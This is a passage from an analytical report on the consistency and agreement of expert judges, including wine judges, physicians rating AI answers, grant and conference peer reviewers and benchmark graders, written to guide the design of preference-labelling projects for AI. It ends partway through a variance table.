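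Robert Ashton (2012), in *Reliability and Consensus of Experienced Wine Judges*, compared wine judges with other professionals. The average correlation between repeated judgments was 0.50 for wine judges, 0.70 for clinical psychologists and 0.91 for meteorologists. The table below converts these correlations into the probability that a judge orders a pair of items the same way twice. That probability is 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π for a judge whose repeated ratings correlate at r, if ratings are normally distributed and the two items in each pair are picked at random.

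| Judges | Correlation between repeated ratings | Highest possible correlation with true quality | Random pairs ordered the same way twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wine professionals, whites (Gawel and Godden) | 0.35 | 0.59 | 61% |
| Wine professionals, reds (Gawel and Godden) | 0.45 | 0.67 | 65% |
| Wine judges (Ashton) | 0.50 | 0.71 | 67% |
| Clinical psychologists (Ashton) | 0.70 | 0.84 | 75% |
| Meteorologists (Ashton) | 0.91 | 0.95 | 86% |

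The comparison between professions is rough, because meteorologists may simply have had cases that were easier to tell apart.

Wine tasting may be a poor model for reading, because a wine can taste different the second time, while the text of a contract doesn't change between readings. *Stochastic error and biases remain in blind wine ratings* (Bodington, 2023) lists palate fatigue, the lingering taste of the previous wine, exposure to air and changes of temperature among the reasons why two glasses of the same wine may get different scores. In some of these cases, the judge is accurately reporting that the second glass tastes different. Hodgson's use of one bottle and one flight limits the effects of air and temperature, but not palate fatigue.

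The objection is partly right, and Ashton's figures support it, so a developer should not assume that lawyers will be as erratic as wine judges. But only some of the items on Bodington's list concern the mouth. Judges also anchor on earlier scores and react to an item's place in the sequence, and annotators who work through a queue of AI answers could do both. Expertise may not prevent this, since Bodington cites a 2009 experiment in which knowledgeable tasters were more likely than novices to favour a wine because it came first or last.

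Professionals in fields other than tasting are inconsistent too. On Ashton's figure, clinical psychologists would reverse the order of about a quarter of random pairs. *Nationwide validation of the CLEO tool*, a German study, had raters judge the clinical, economic and organisational value of hospital pharmacists' interventions twice, 14 days apart. The ICC between the two rounds was 0.74 for clinical value and between 0.60 and 0.74 for the other two. Only 61 of the original 79 raters returned for the second round, and if the less careful ones dropped out, these figures overstate the raters' consistency.

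### The effect of waiting

Hodgson's judges tasted the repeated wine within one flight, so the 3.6-point figure does not include day-to-day variation. A generous mood that raises all scores equally does not affect comparisons, but they can shift when a judge's standards change for only some items. For example, a physician who saw a patient with a bad drug reaction on Monday might spend the next week grading harshly any answer that plays down side effects.

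The size of this effect is unknown for Hodgson's judges. If each wine's score also shifts from day to day with a standard deviation of 2 points, the total error rises from 3.6 to 4.1 points, and a judge repeats 63% of verdicts on pairs of wines 4 points apart, down from 66%. If the daily shifts are as large as the error within a flight, the judge repeats 59%.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, offer evidence that time affects choices between pairs. They asked members of the public which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney, and analysed the 404 people who completed at least three sessions over a period of up to two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons. Six comparisons came up twice in every session, with the patients' sides and the order of their characteristics shuffled so that people would not recognise the repeats.

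Participants departed from their usual choice between 6% and 20% of the time, and more often when the characteristics favored different choices. Two verdicts from the same person conflict more often than this. Someone who departs from their usual choice 20% of the time will give conflicting verdicts on 2 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 32%, of repeated pairs.

Keswani and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model to each person's choices in each session. The further apart two sessions were, the more often their models made different predictions. Some participants seem to have settled on a simpler rule over time, taking fewer characteristics into account, while other participants' choices just varied. Inconsistency over a longer delay therefore includes real changes of mind as well as lapses of attention, and a developer may want to treat the two differently.

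### Annotators who met the same answer twice

Preference datasets rarely contain repeats, but Ghafouri and colleagues found two in which the same person had rated similar material more than once. In PRISM, people rated chatbots' answers, and in PluriHarms they rated how harmful various prompts were. Neither project hired its raters as experts. Ghafouri and colleagues called a person's ratings of two similar items inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%) were inconsistent. The median annotator was inconsistent on 56% of pairs in PRISM and 37% in PluriHarms.

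The two PRISM figures are so far apart that a few annotators with many similar pairs must have been mostly consistent, while many others had high rates of inconsistency, probably from only a handful of pairs each. The prompt and answer were both identical in only 65 of PRISM's 136 inconsistent cases, and in only 44 of those did the answers also come from the same model. PluriHarms had no exact repeats, and its 673 observations come from just seven pairs of prompts. In four of the seven, one prompt really was worse than the other, so a gap between the ratings could be correct. The other three pairs differed only in wording and give a fairer test. In these, 29% of ratings differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. One annotator gave 100 and 0 to two differently worded requests for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls.

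One PRISM annotator gave ratings of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions to the same exchange, in which the chatbot answered "Hello" with a greeting and an offer of help. Ghafouri and colleagues call this a non-attitude, a response from someone who has no real opinion but has to enter something. They put 25 of the 44 exact repeats in this category and classed another 14 as constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever seems important at the time. For example, an annotator gave 87 and then 54 to a chatbot's refusal to say whether Kanye West was a good role model, which people can see as either balanced or evasive.

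The 57% figure for non-attitudes applies only to the 44 cases that Ghafouri and colleagues selected because the ratings were inconsistent. They acknowledge that they cannot use such a sample to estimate how common each category is overall. They also assigned the categories themselves, partly by judging whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about that kind of content, so it is not surprising that they classified every inconsistent rating of a greeting as a non-attitude.

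Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inconsistency doesn't average out across people. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points higher than the other half, and when the team removed highly inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

That is a large effect, but it does not prove the filtered verdicts are better. Someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, much as Hodgson's judges easily repeated scores at the bottom of their scale. Removing annotators at random would also flip some close majorities. Ghafouri and colleagues say whether such filtering improves a reward model remains an open question.

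*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of whether people like a chatbot to use what it remembers about them, is closer to preference labelling. Participants recruited online compared pairs of answers to questions from their own chat histories. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices, and they preferred the same answer 68% of the time. The rate was 74% when they had first called an answer "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better", but with so few pairs the difference could be chance.

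Some of the changes were probably moves to the scale's "about the same" option rather than reversals. Even so, 68% is low for people judging what they would like to read. If memory plays no part and a person's errors on the two occasions are independent, a 68% repeat rate means that a verdict matches that person's usual preference between 68% and 80% of the time. The figure is 80% if all the pairs were equally hard, and 68% if some were pure toss-ups and the person always gave the same answer on the rest.

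### Physicians who judged AI answers twice

Very few studies have asked experts to judge the same AI answers twice. Two that did are both from medicine, and both are small.

In *Clinical Large Language Model Evaluation by Expert Review (CLEVER)*, Kocaman, Kaya and colleagues (2025) had three physicians compare answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o and two medical models without knowing which model wrote each answer. The physicians judged factuality, clinical relevance and conciseness separately, and could prefer either answer, call them equal or reject both. When they judged the same questions again two weeks later, about 83% of their labels were unchanged.

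The intraclass correlations (ICCs) between each physician's two rounds were 0.93, 0.65 and 0.60, which suggests that one physician was far steadier than the others. But their average F1 scores, which measure how well the second round of labels reproduced the first (1 is perfect), were 0.85, 0.84 and 0.82. The first physician may have changed labels about as often as the others but by smaller steps, such as from a preference to a tie. The ICC also treats labels as points on a numerical scale, where "reject both" has no natural place.

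These physicians agreed with themselves much more than with each other. When they compared the factuality of answers from GPT-4o and the smaller medical model, the single-rater ICC between physicians was between −0.10 and 0.14, depending on the version of the statistic. Stable personal standards would produce this pattern, and a developer who had run only the repeat test would have missed the disagreement between physicians. John Snow Labs, which makes the two medical models, ran the study, and the paper describes the physicians as employees in one place and as external contractors in another. This commercial interest is a reason for caution about which model won, though it is harder to see how it would have affected the repeat rate.

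For *CQA-Eval* (2025), Bologna, Pan and colleagues hired six physicians to rate answers to real patients' questions, some written by doctors and some by language models. At the end of the study, each physician re-rated six answers they had rated at the beginning. With ratings reduced to three levels (agree, neutral, disagree), the physicians gave the same rating 35 out of 36 times (97%) on whether an answer was correct, 31 times (86%) on whether it was relevant, and only 17 times (47%) on whether it communicated the risks.

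When the physicians rated single sentences instead of whole answers, they repeated their judgments less often on correctness (86%) and relevance (64%), but more often on risks (67%). Bologna and colleagues warn that the sample is too small to support recommendations, but the gap between 1 change and 19 is hard to dismiss. A plausible reason for it is that a physician judging whether an answer covers the risks has to notice what is missing, and may think of different omissions on different days. If this holds up, developers should test experts' repeat rates on factual errors and on omissions separately, because one does not predict the other.

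### Designing blind repeats

Developers often check annotators against an expert's answer key, but that is awkward when the annotators are the experts. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) mathematically compares this method with asking annotators to relabel their own earlier items. Relabeling detects poor effort better over a wide range of sample sizes, especially when opinion on the pairs is almost evenly split, because honest people will then often disagree with the expert. But this result depends on conscientious annotators rarely contradicting themselves, which would not be true of physicians who change their minds about risks half the time.

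A developer should choose the number of repeats first, then calculate what share of the expert's workload they add. If a judge's true repeat rate is 80%, 25 repeats will usually give an estimate between 64% and 96%, 100 repeats between 72% and 88%, and 400 repeats between 76% and 84%. For an expert who labels 1,000 pairs, 100 repeats add 10% to the work, or $10,000 at $100 per comparison. For an expert who labels only 100 pairs, the same share is ten repeats, which is too few to be of much use in testing that person individually. But ten repeats from each of 20 such experts give a usable estimate for the panel as a whole.

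The repeated pairs should be a random sample of the ordinary workload, because unusually easy or close pairs would give a misleading rate of self-agreement. It helps to report the rate separately for pairs the judge first called "slightly better" and "much better".

The delay has to be long enough for judges to forget the answers they judged. Readers can recognise a distinctive answer much more easily than tasters can recognise a wine, so same-day repeats will probably exaggerate consistency. Kocaman and colleagues and the German pharmacy study both waited two weeks, which seems a sensible default. A few repeats after a day or two would help show how much of the inconsistency builds up over time. The developer should not change the guidelines or hold a training session between the two rounds, since a verdict might then change only because the judge had learned something.

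When a judge sees a pair of answers a second time, the answers should swap sides. Otherwise a judge who always picks the answer on the left will look consistent. After the swap, a reversed verdict means the judge chose the same side twice. Suppose a judge reverses 20 verdicts out of 100. If the judge chose the left side twice in 10 of those cases and the right side twice in the other 10, the cause is probably ordinary noise. A split of 17 to 3 would suggest a habit of favouring one side. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) found no such bias among preference annotators as a group, but opposite habits in different people could cancel out in a group average.

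*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) combined several of these precautions in a study that asked people to rate how similar two AI answers were. Annotators rated some pairs again after a long delay with the order reversed, and every repeated rating was within one point of the original on a five-point scale. Similarity is probably easier to judge than quality, and a one-point change on a preference scale can turn a preference into a tie. The study also included pairs of identical answers, which are an easy way to catch annotators who are not reading. In preference labelling, a careful judge should call such a pair a tie.

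For each repeat, the developer should record both verdicts and their strength, which side each answer was on, the date, the item's position in the session, the time spent, the version of the guidelines and the judge's written reasons. It may also be worth logging how judges move between the answers as they read. *Tracing How Annotators Think* found that annotators who went back and forth between the two answers at least twice disagreed with each other more often, which suggests they were undecided.

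After the second round, it is worth showing judges a sample of their reversals and asking which verdict they now stand by. A cardiologist might say that the first verdict was a slip, that a new guideline came out in between, or that the two answers were about equally good. The developer can correct a slip, and can relabel other pairs that a new guideline affects. If the answers were about equally good, the best label is probably a tie.

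## Testing whether experts agree: competition juries and peer reviewers

An expert can pass a blind-repeat test and still disagree with most of the profession. To measure agreement between experts, a developer needs several of them to judge the same items independently. Wine competitions and peer review have produced a lot of this data, mostly as a by-product, because producers enter the same wine in many competitions, and journals and funders send the same manuscript or application to several reviewers.

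### One wine, thirteen competitions

*An Analysis of the Concordance Among 13 U.S. Wine Competitions* (Hodgson, 2009) tracked more than 4,000 wines and found an average correlation of only 0.11 between the results of any two competitions. Producers had entered 2,440 of the wines in more than three competitions. Of these, 1,142 (47%) won at least one gold medal, and 957 of the gold medallists (84%) won no award in at least one other competition. The organiser of the Los Angeles County Fair's competition called the findings "hogwash" (Los Angeles Times, *Findings of wine contest study hard for critics to swallow*).

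Random awards could produce nearly the same 84%. Suppose a wine enters four competitions, and each randomly gives gold to 15% of entries and nothing to 42%. About 48% of wines would win at least one gold, and 83% of those would get nothing in at least one other competition. Both figures are close to Hodgson's. But competent judges would also produce some of these mixed results, and more of them the more competitions each wine entered, so the correlation is a better summary of how well judges agree.

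According to Ginsburgh and Zang (2013), *Ranking wines using the Shapley value*, Hodgson concluded that chance alone could explain which wines win gold. But results across competitions would look just as independent if each competition had its own stable taste, unrelated to the others', so the finding doesn't show that each competition awards medals at random.

Competitions also set different score thresholds for medals. *Quality Certification under Uncertainty* (De Nicolò and Dubois, 2025) compares five of the largest international competitions and shows that a score of 90 earns gold at Mundus Vini in Germany but silver at the International Wine Challenge in Britain. This can explain little of Hodgson's result, because a strict competition and a generous one would still correlate strongly if they ranked wines in the same order.

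### Agreement in three professions

Individual wine judges seem to agree with each other more than Hodgson's competitions did. Ashton's 2012 comparison of professions, which supplied the consistency figures for wine judges, clinical psychologists and meteorologists, also gives the average correlation between two judges in each profession. Dividing that correlation by the judges' consistency gives a rough estimate of how closely their opinions would match without occasion noise, assuming that the errors are random.

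| Profession | Judge's correlation with self | Correlation between two judges | Estimated correlation between their stable opinions | Random pairs that two judges order the same way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine judges | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.68 | 61% |
| Clinical psychologists | 0.70 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 62% |
| Meteorologists | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 77% |

The psychologists are much more consistent than the wine judges when they judge the same case again, but they agree with each other only slightly more. On this estimate, more of their disagreement comes from lasting differences of opinion, so asking each psychologist the same question several times and averaging the answers would help less than it would with wine judges. These are averages over different studies with different cases, so the third column is only a rough guide.

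The wine figure also makes Hodgson's 0.11 harder to explain. Averaging cancels some individual error, so two panels should agree more closely than two people. If judges correlate at 0.34, two panels of four should correlate at 4 × 0.34 / (1 + 3 × 0.34), or 0.67. Part of the shortfall may be because medals are cruder than scores, or because the wines that producers enter in many competitions are mostly decent. The competitions also opened different bottles and served them alongside different wines. Judges at the same competition may also share standards that judges elsewhere do not.

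### Scoring by a code and judging overall merit

Some juries have much more detailed instructions than wine judges. In gymnastics, execution judges start at 10 and subtract set amounts for faults: 0.1 for a small one, 0.3 for a medium one, 0.5 for a large one and 1 for a fall. In figure skating, officials first identify each jump or spin, which has a fixed base value, and judges then grade its execution from −5 to +5. Jurors at the Queen Elisabeth Competition in Brussels, a leading contest for pianists and violinists, have no such list of deductions and judge each finalist's playing as a whole.

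Heiniger and Mercier (2018), in *Judging the Judges*, analysed marks from eight sports, including gymnastics, figure skating, diving and ski jumping. In seven of them, the typical judging error followed a smooth curve and shrank as the performance got better, perhaps because judges have fewer faults to miss or misgrade in a nearly perfect routine. The exception was dressage, in which riders guide horses through set movements. Heiniger and Mercier concluded that dressage judges disagree about what a good performance is. These judges mark each movement separately, so breaking a performance into parts does not guarantee agreement if judges have different ideas of what each part should look like.

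A code does not remove national bias either. In *Nationalism in Winter Sports Judging* (2006), the economist Eric Zitzewitz found that ski jumping and figure skating judges gave higher marks to athletes from their own countries than the other judges did. In ski jumping, the rest of the panel partly compensated by marking those athletes down. Figure skating judges instead appeared to trade votes, which creates agreement unrelated to the skating. After scandals at the 1998 and 2002 Olympics, figure skating's governing body concealed which judge had given which mark. Zitzewitz later found that the advantage of having a compatriot on the panel grew slightly after the reforms. This is a reason for labelling projects to record who gave each label and which experts have a stake in the result.

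Performance order affects results in both sports and music contests. Wändi Bruine de Bruin (2005), in *Save the last dance for me*, found that later performers tended to get higher marks in figure skating and in the Eurovision Song Contest. Renato Flôres and Victor Ginsburgh (1996) found that finalists who played later in the week at the Queen Elisabeth Competition tended to finish higher. The organisers had drawn the order by lot, so the later finalists were not systematically better musicians.

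An agreement statistic would not reveal this shared error, because all the jurors hear the pianists in the same order. The same would happen if a developer gave every physician the same queue of AI answers. Shuffling the queue separately for each physician makes the order effect show up as disagreement, which lowers the agreement figure but makes it a more accurate measure of their reliability.

### Journal and grant reviewers

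Peer reviewers resemble expert annotators more closely than tasters do, because they read long technical documents and judge them by several loosely defined criteria. *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) combined 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts. The average ICC for a single reviewer was 0.34 (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.40). In the studies that reported Cohen's kappa instead, the average was 0.17.

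The two averages may reflect about the same level of agreement. If two reviewers' scores correlate at 0.34 and each recommends the half of the manuscripts they scored highest, their recommendations will have a kappa of about 0.22. If they each recommend a smaller share, kappa will be slightly lower.

Even 0.34 may be too high, because larger studies reported less agreement. In Bornmann and colleagues' model, the expected reliability falls from 0.40 to 0.34 as a study grows from 100 manuscripts to 500. They attribute this to publication bias, since small studies that find low agreement are easy to leave unpublished. Developers have similar reason to be wary of a high agreement figure from a pilot with 30 pairs.

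*Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, September 2026) is a much larger study of grant applications. The researchers collected 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders and analysed 89,284 of them, using hypotheses and methods fixed in advance. Reviewers scored applications from 1 to 7, and their scores differed from the application's mean by 0.57 points on average. The ICC for one reviewer ranged from 0.18 to 0.29 depending on the funder.

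Reviewers picked for their knowledge of an application's subject gave scores about 15% further from the mean than general panel members did, although Hesselberg and colleagues had expected them to agree more. Reviewers responsible for an in-depth assessment gave scores about 6% closer to the mean. The funders did not assign reviewers at random, so specialists may have received the more debatable applications. Still, the finding is a reason not to assume that narrower expertise will bring agreement.

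Agreement among reviewers also doesn't vary consistently by field. The Norwegian reviewers disagreed most about the humanities and least about mathematics and the natural sciences. Mutz, Bornmann and Daniel (2012), in *Heterogeneity of Inter-Rater Reliabilities of Grant Peer Reviews and Its Determinants*, studied 23,414 ratings at the Austrian Science Fund and found higher inter-rater reliability in the humanities than in the biosciences. The journal meta-analysis found no significant difference between disciplines. So a developer who has measured agreement among physicists cannot safely assume that it will be lower among lawyers.

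Reviewers' ratings were much more reliable in a trial described by Bornmann and colleagues, in which a few highly qualified readers each assessed every grant proposal in their own subfield. With an average of 4.3 readers, ratings of the researchers behind the proposals had a reliability of 0.88, which implies about 0.63 for a single reader. It probably helped that each reader could compare a proposal with all its rivals, whereas an ordinary reviewer may see only one or two. However, these ratings were of researchers, and a researcher's record may be easier to agree about than a new idea.

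### Two committees, the same papers

Agreement between individual reviewers does not show how much the final decision depends on who is on the panel. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has tested this twice by sending the same papers to two committees. In 2014, the committees made opposite decisions on 43 of 166 papers (26%). Cortes and Lawrence, who ran that experiment, reanalyzed its data in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) and estimated that half of the variation in reviewers' quality scores was subjective.

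Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2021, when the conference received more than 9,000 submissions, and reported the results in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (2023). They sent a random 10% of papers to two committees without telling the reviewers, and 882 of these papers were still under review when the first scores came out. The committees disagreed on whether to accept 203 of them (23.0%). Two committees that accepted papers at random at the same rate would have disagreed on 35.1%. Kappa is therefore 1 − 23.0/35.1, or 0.34, compared with 0.31 in 2014. Reviewing had not become noticeably less consistent, although the conference had grown more than fivefold.

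The committees' disagreement looks larger among accepted papers. One committee rejected 50.6% of the papers that the other accepted, and accepted 14.9% of those that the other rejected.

The 2021 total includes 118 papers that authors withdrew after seeing the reviews, and it counts each as an agreement. Without them, the committees disagreed on 26.6% of papers and kappa falls to about 0.31. Excluding them probably understates agreement, since most of those authors presumably expected rejection. In another 50 cases, authors replied only to the committee that had given the higher scores, which may have made disagreement more likely. But only two of those 50 papers were accepted, so the effect on the total must be small.

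Beygelzimer and colleagues then showed the chairs who had handled the disputed papers what the other committee had written, and got responses about 99 of the 203 papers. The chair called the paper borderline and saw no real disagreement in 48% of responses, stood by the original decision in 45%, and thought the other committee had been right in only 7%. Some splits came from different views of a paper's importance. In others, one committee had found something the other had missed, such as an incorrect proof or very similar earlier work.

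Reviewers could also flag papers for an ethics review. One set of committees flagged 23 papers and the other flagged 22, but only 3 papers were on both lists (kappa of about 0.11). Reviewers seem to be less consistent at noticing that a paper deserves a flag than at scoring it. Developers may have the same problem if they ask experts to report dangerous answers as they come across them. They could instead ask experts whether each answer is dangerous.

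### Grant applications at the NIH

In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (2018), Elizabeth Pier and colleagues recreated the review process of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, with 43 reviewers and 25 real applications. Two reviewers' scores for the same application were no more alike than scores for different applications.

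The reviewers also had no common way of turning comments into scores. One might list several weaknesses and still give a good score, while another might give a poor score for the same number of weaknesses. Comparing applications directly, as in preference labelling, would avoid this problem, but the reviewers would still have disagreed because their written assessments did not agree either.

The choice of applications made agreement difficult. The NIH eventually funded all 25, 16 at the first attempt and 9 after revision, so there were no clearly weak ones for reviewers to agree on. In *When Zero May Not Be Zero* (2021), Elena Erosheva, Patrícia Martinková and Carole Lee tested this explanation on complete sets of applications to the NIH and another US organisation. Agreement was well above zero across all applications, but estimates often fell to zero when they looked only at the best ones.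 The 2018 study is therefore good evidence that reviewers struggle to rank strong applications, but it hardly tested whether they can tell strong applications from weak ones.

### What discussion changes

Many juries deal with disagreement by talking. Panels at the Decanter World Wine Awards agree on their scores through discussion, according to De Nicolò and Dubois. Discussion makes a panel look more united, but a second panel might agree on a different verdict.

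Suppose true quality has a variance of 1 and each reviewer's independent error has a variance of 2, which gives a single-reviewer ICC of 0.33, close to the figure for journals. If two panels of four reviewers score the same items, the correlation between the panels' scores is 1 / (1 + e), where e is the variance of the error left in a panel's final score.

| How each panel reaches its score | Disagreement left inside the panel | Error variance e | Correlation between the panels |
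|---|---|---|---|
| Members score alone and someone averages the results | All of it | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Members talk and all move to the average | None | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Members talk and one person's view counts for half | None | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Members talk and all follow the first speaker | None | 2.00 | 0.33 |

Members of each of the last three panels agree perfectly, but none of these panels is more reliable than four people working alone. In the last panel, discussion has reduced four opinions to one.

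Mikael Fogelholm and colleagues (2012), in *Panel discussion does not improve reliability of peer review for medical research grant proposals*, had two panels assess the same 65 proposals. Kappa between the panels was 0.23, both for the scores agreed in discussion and for the average of the reviewers' earlier scores. At NeurIPS in 2021, the correlation between two committees' average scores for the same papers was 0.575 at first and 0.586 after authors had replied and reviewers had talked. On 24 papers, each committee was unanimous but the two reached opposite decisions.

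In an earlier NIH study, *Your comments are meaner than your score* (2017), Pier and colleagues recorded four mock panels discussing the same applications. Discussion increased agreement within each panel but moved the panels further apart. This may be partly because each panel worked out its own meaning for the scores. In the recordings, reviewers challenged each other about what a score should mean, as in the remark that gave the paper its title. A score of 2 from one panel could therefore mean something different from a 2 from another.

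Discussion helps when one reviewer has found a fact that any competent colleague would accept. If one of three cardiologists on a panel notices that an AI answer recommends a dangerous combination of drugs, the other two will probably change their verdicts when they hear about it, whereas without discussion they would have outvoted the first. The panel's label is then more likely to be right. This gain in validity may not show up in a test of agreement between panels, because agreement improves only if someone on the second panel also spots the problem.

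A sensible procedure is to record each expert's label before any discussion, and to keep it when the panel later settles on a joint one. These labels show how much the experts agreed. To learn how much the joint labels depend on the choice of panel, the developer needs a second panel that has had no contact with the first. If the two panels disagree on about 23% of pairs, as at NeurIPS, a random sample of 200 pairs would estimate that rate to within about 6 percentage points. With three experts on the second panel, each paid $100 per comparison, the test costs $60,000.

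### How far the defences go

Some researchers think low agreement is a good sign. Bornmann and colleagues quote John Bailar, who argued that too much agreement means an editor has chosen reviewers who duplicate each other. A statistician and a clinician may score the same paper differently because each has noticed something real, as when one NeurIPS committee found a faulty proof. This account would fit the Norwegian specialists' larger disagreements. It would also fit *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding Applications*, which found that more expert pairs of reviewers gave scores slightly further apart.

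This is a fair defence of individual reviewers, since a low correlation does not show that any of them is incompetent, but it is a much weaker defence of the panels' decisions. If every panel needs a statistician and a clinician, two panels with one of each should reach similar verdicts, even if their individual members disagree. At NeurIPS, each committee rejected about half of what the other accepted. Either the committees lacked the right mix of people, or much of the disagreement had some other source.

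Reviewers also disagree when they answer the same narrow questions, which is hard to explain by saying that they look at different things. *Structured peer review*, a pilot at 23 Elsevier journals, asked reviewers of 107 manuscripts the same specific questions. Reviewers at least partly agreed 72% of the time about a manuscript's flow and structure, but only 52% of the time about whether the statistics were appropriate and well reported. Differences in statistical training may explain some of the gap, but if so, journals should give more weight to reviewers who have that training.

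*Do funding applications where peer reviewers disagree have higher citations?* tested whether applications that divided reviewers later attracted more citations, as they might if disagreement marked bold ideas that only some reviewers could appreciate. Among 227 funded applications to the American Institute of Biological Sciences, those with better average scores attracted more citations, but the amount of disagreement made no detectable difference. The test could not include divisive applications that were never funded, and the bold ideas may have been among those.

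Another defence attributes low ICCs to the submissions, since the ICC is lower when they are similar in quality. In the Norwegian data, reviewers at the Foundation Dam, a health funder, were on average 0.54 points from the mean, the smallest gap of the four funders, yet they had the lowest ICC, 0.18. Reviewers at the Norwegian Cancer Society were on average 0.66 points from the mean and had the highest ICC, 0.29. The Dam's scores were closer together, so smaller disagreements were enough to make the ranking unreliable.

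This defence can protect the reviewers' reputation, but it doesn't help anyone choose between similar submissions, which is often what reviewers are for. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* describes an analysis of 130,000 NIH grants in which those with worse review scores produced fewer citations and patents. A reanalysis found that the link held only for the top 2% of scores. Between 2% and 20%, where agencies usually set the funding cutoff, scores barely predicted later success. Similarly, high agreement among judges on answers of mixed quality wouldn't show a developer that they can reliably compare two strong models.

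A high rejection rate can explain much of why judges seem to agree more about bad work than good work. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise*, pairs of reviewers agreed 81–82% of the time on whether a poorer application deserved funding, but only 33–35% of the time for the top ones. At NeurIPS in 2021, the second committee confirmed 85% of rejections and 49% of acceptances. A committee that rejected 77% of papers at random would have confirmed 77% of rejections and 23% of acceptances. Both of the actual figures are about 34% of the way from these chance levels to perfect agreement, so the committees were no better at spotting bad papers than good ones.

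There is better evidence that judges struggle to pick out the very best. The 2021 committees chose 29 and 25 of the duplicated papers for special presentations, but only 3 were chosen by both, a kappa of 0.08. Some of that drop would occur with any extreme cut-off. If scores were normally distributed and correlated at 0.586, kappa for the top 3% would be about 0.2. The chairs also considered how broadly interesting a paper would be, which is more a matter of taste. Cortes and Lawrence found that reviewers' scores predicted later citations for rejected papers but not for accepted ones. They concluded that the 2014 process could identify poor papers well but was bad at identifying good ones.

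This pattern has exceptions. Sports judges agree most about the best performances. *Substantial Agreement of Referee Recommendations at a General Medical Journal* reports that reviewers at a German journal agreed substantially about which papers to accept but not about which to reject. It also argues that Cohen's kappa understates agreement in peer review, and recommends alternatives that correct less severely for chance. A different statistic may well describe lopsided data better, but it doesn't change how many decisions were split.

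A developer should measure expert agreement separately on weak and strong AI answers, and compare each result with the agreement expected by chance for that group. If experts agree well only on the weak answers, their labels can screen out bad answers but may not help much in choosing between two good ones.

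## Measuring and explaining disagreement about AI answers

Experts who judge AI answers agree with each other about as well as the NeurIPS committees did. A developer can't decide what to do about the disagreement from the level of agreement alone. They also need to know its causes, and finding those takes extra measurements that few labelling projects make.

### How often professionals agree

GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, covers 44 occupations. Graders from each occupation compare unlabelled work by AI models and human professionals. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025) reports that a comparison took over an hour on average and that two graders agreed 71% of the time. At the $400 an hour that recruiters have offered attorneys, a second opinion on one pair of legal documents would cost more than $400.

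The 71% figure counts two graders as half agreeing when one called a tie and the other picked a winner. Patwardhan and colleagues scored each verdict as 1 if the grader preferred the AI's work, 0 for the human's and 0.5 for a tie, and calculated the agreement between two graders as 1 minus the difference between their scores. They did not report kappa or Krippendorff's alpha, which they considered less applicable to a three-step scale, although both have versions for ordered scales. If graders preferred the AI's work half the time and never called a tie, 71% agreement would mean a kappa of 0.42.

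Agreement was highest for the weaker models, whose work was easier to tell from a professional's. Some of the difference is probably chance agreement, which rises as verdicts become more one-sided. Graders could also sometimes recognise a model by its style, and Grok occasionally named itself. A shared opinion of a model would raise agreement without making the verdicts more accurate.

For HealthBench, OpenAI's medical benchmark, physicians had the narrower task of judging whether an AI answer met a given criterion. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgments by 186 physicians. The judgments cover 29,511 cases, each pairing one AI answer with one criterion, and nearly all cases had two graders. Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases.

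Since 77% of all verdicts were "met", two physicians choosing at random at that rate would disagree on 2 × 0.77 × 0.23, or 35.4%, of cases. Pairs of physicians actually disagreed on 22.0%, so kappa is 1 − 22.0/35.4, or about 0.38. Experts agreed almost perfectly on factual checklists, and agreement here is far lower, perhaps because many of HealthBench's criteria require a judgment about what is appropriate. Three language models classed about 70% of the criteria as normative in this sense, though the models often disagreed about which ones.

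An older test shows how much an agreement figure can depend on ties. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024) gave 209 pairs of answers to two groups of annotators, one in-house and trained over several rounds, the other hired from the general public. The paper calls the in-house group experts, but they were trained labellers, not subject specialists. The two groups gave the same verdict on 70% of pairs and opposite verdicts on only 4.5%. On the other 25% or so, one group called a tie and the other picked a winner. GDPval's rule would score the same verdicts as about 83% agreement.

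Experts also agree more on some qualities of an answer than on others. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated 60 emotional-support answers. Their kappa was 0.80 for how far an answer soothed the user, 0.69 for how far it reframed the problem, and only 0.40 for how far it endorsed what the user had said. With so few answers, the last kappa could plausibly be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.64.

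### Splitting disagreement into its sources

Analysis of variance can separate judges' leniency, their stable reactions to particular items and their inconsistency if several judges rate the same items more than once. Hodgson's 2008 study of the California State Fair includes results for one panel of four judges who each tasted four wines three times.

The method starts from mean squares, which measure how far scores or averages spread out. The mean square for wines, for example, comes from the four wines' average scores. These averages differ partly because the wines differ, but each average also contains some of the judges' personal reactions and some random error. The calculation removes these other sources by subtraction:

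| Source of variation | Mean square | What the mean square contains | Estimated variance | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differences between wines | 80.6 | Repeat error + 3 × reactions + 12 × wine differences | (80.6 − 29.5) / 12 = 4.3 | 16% |
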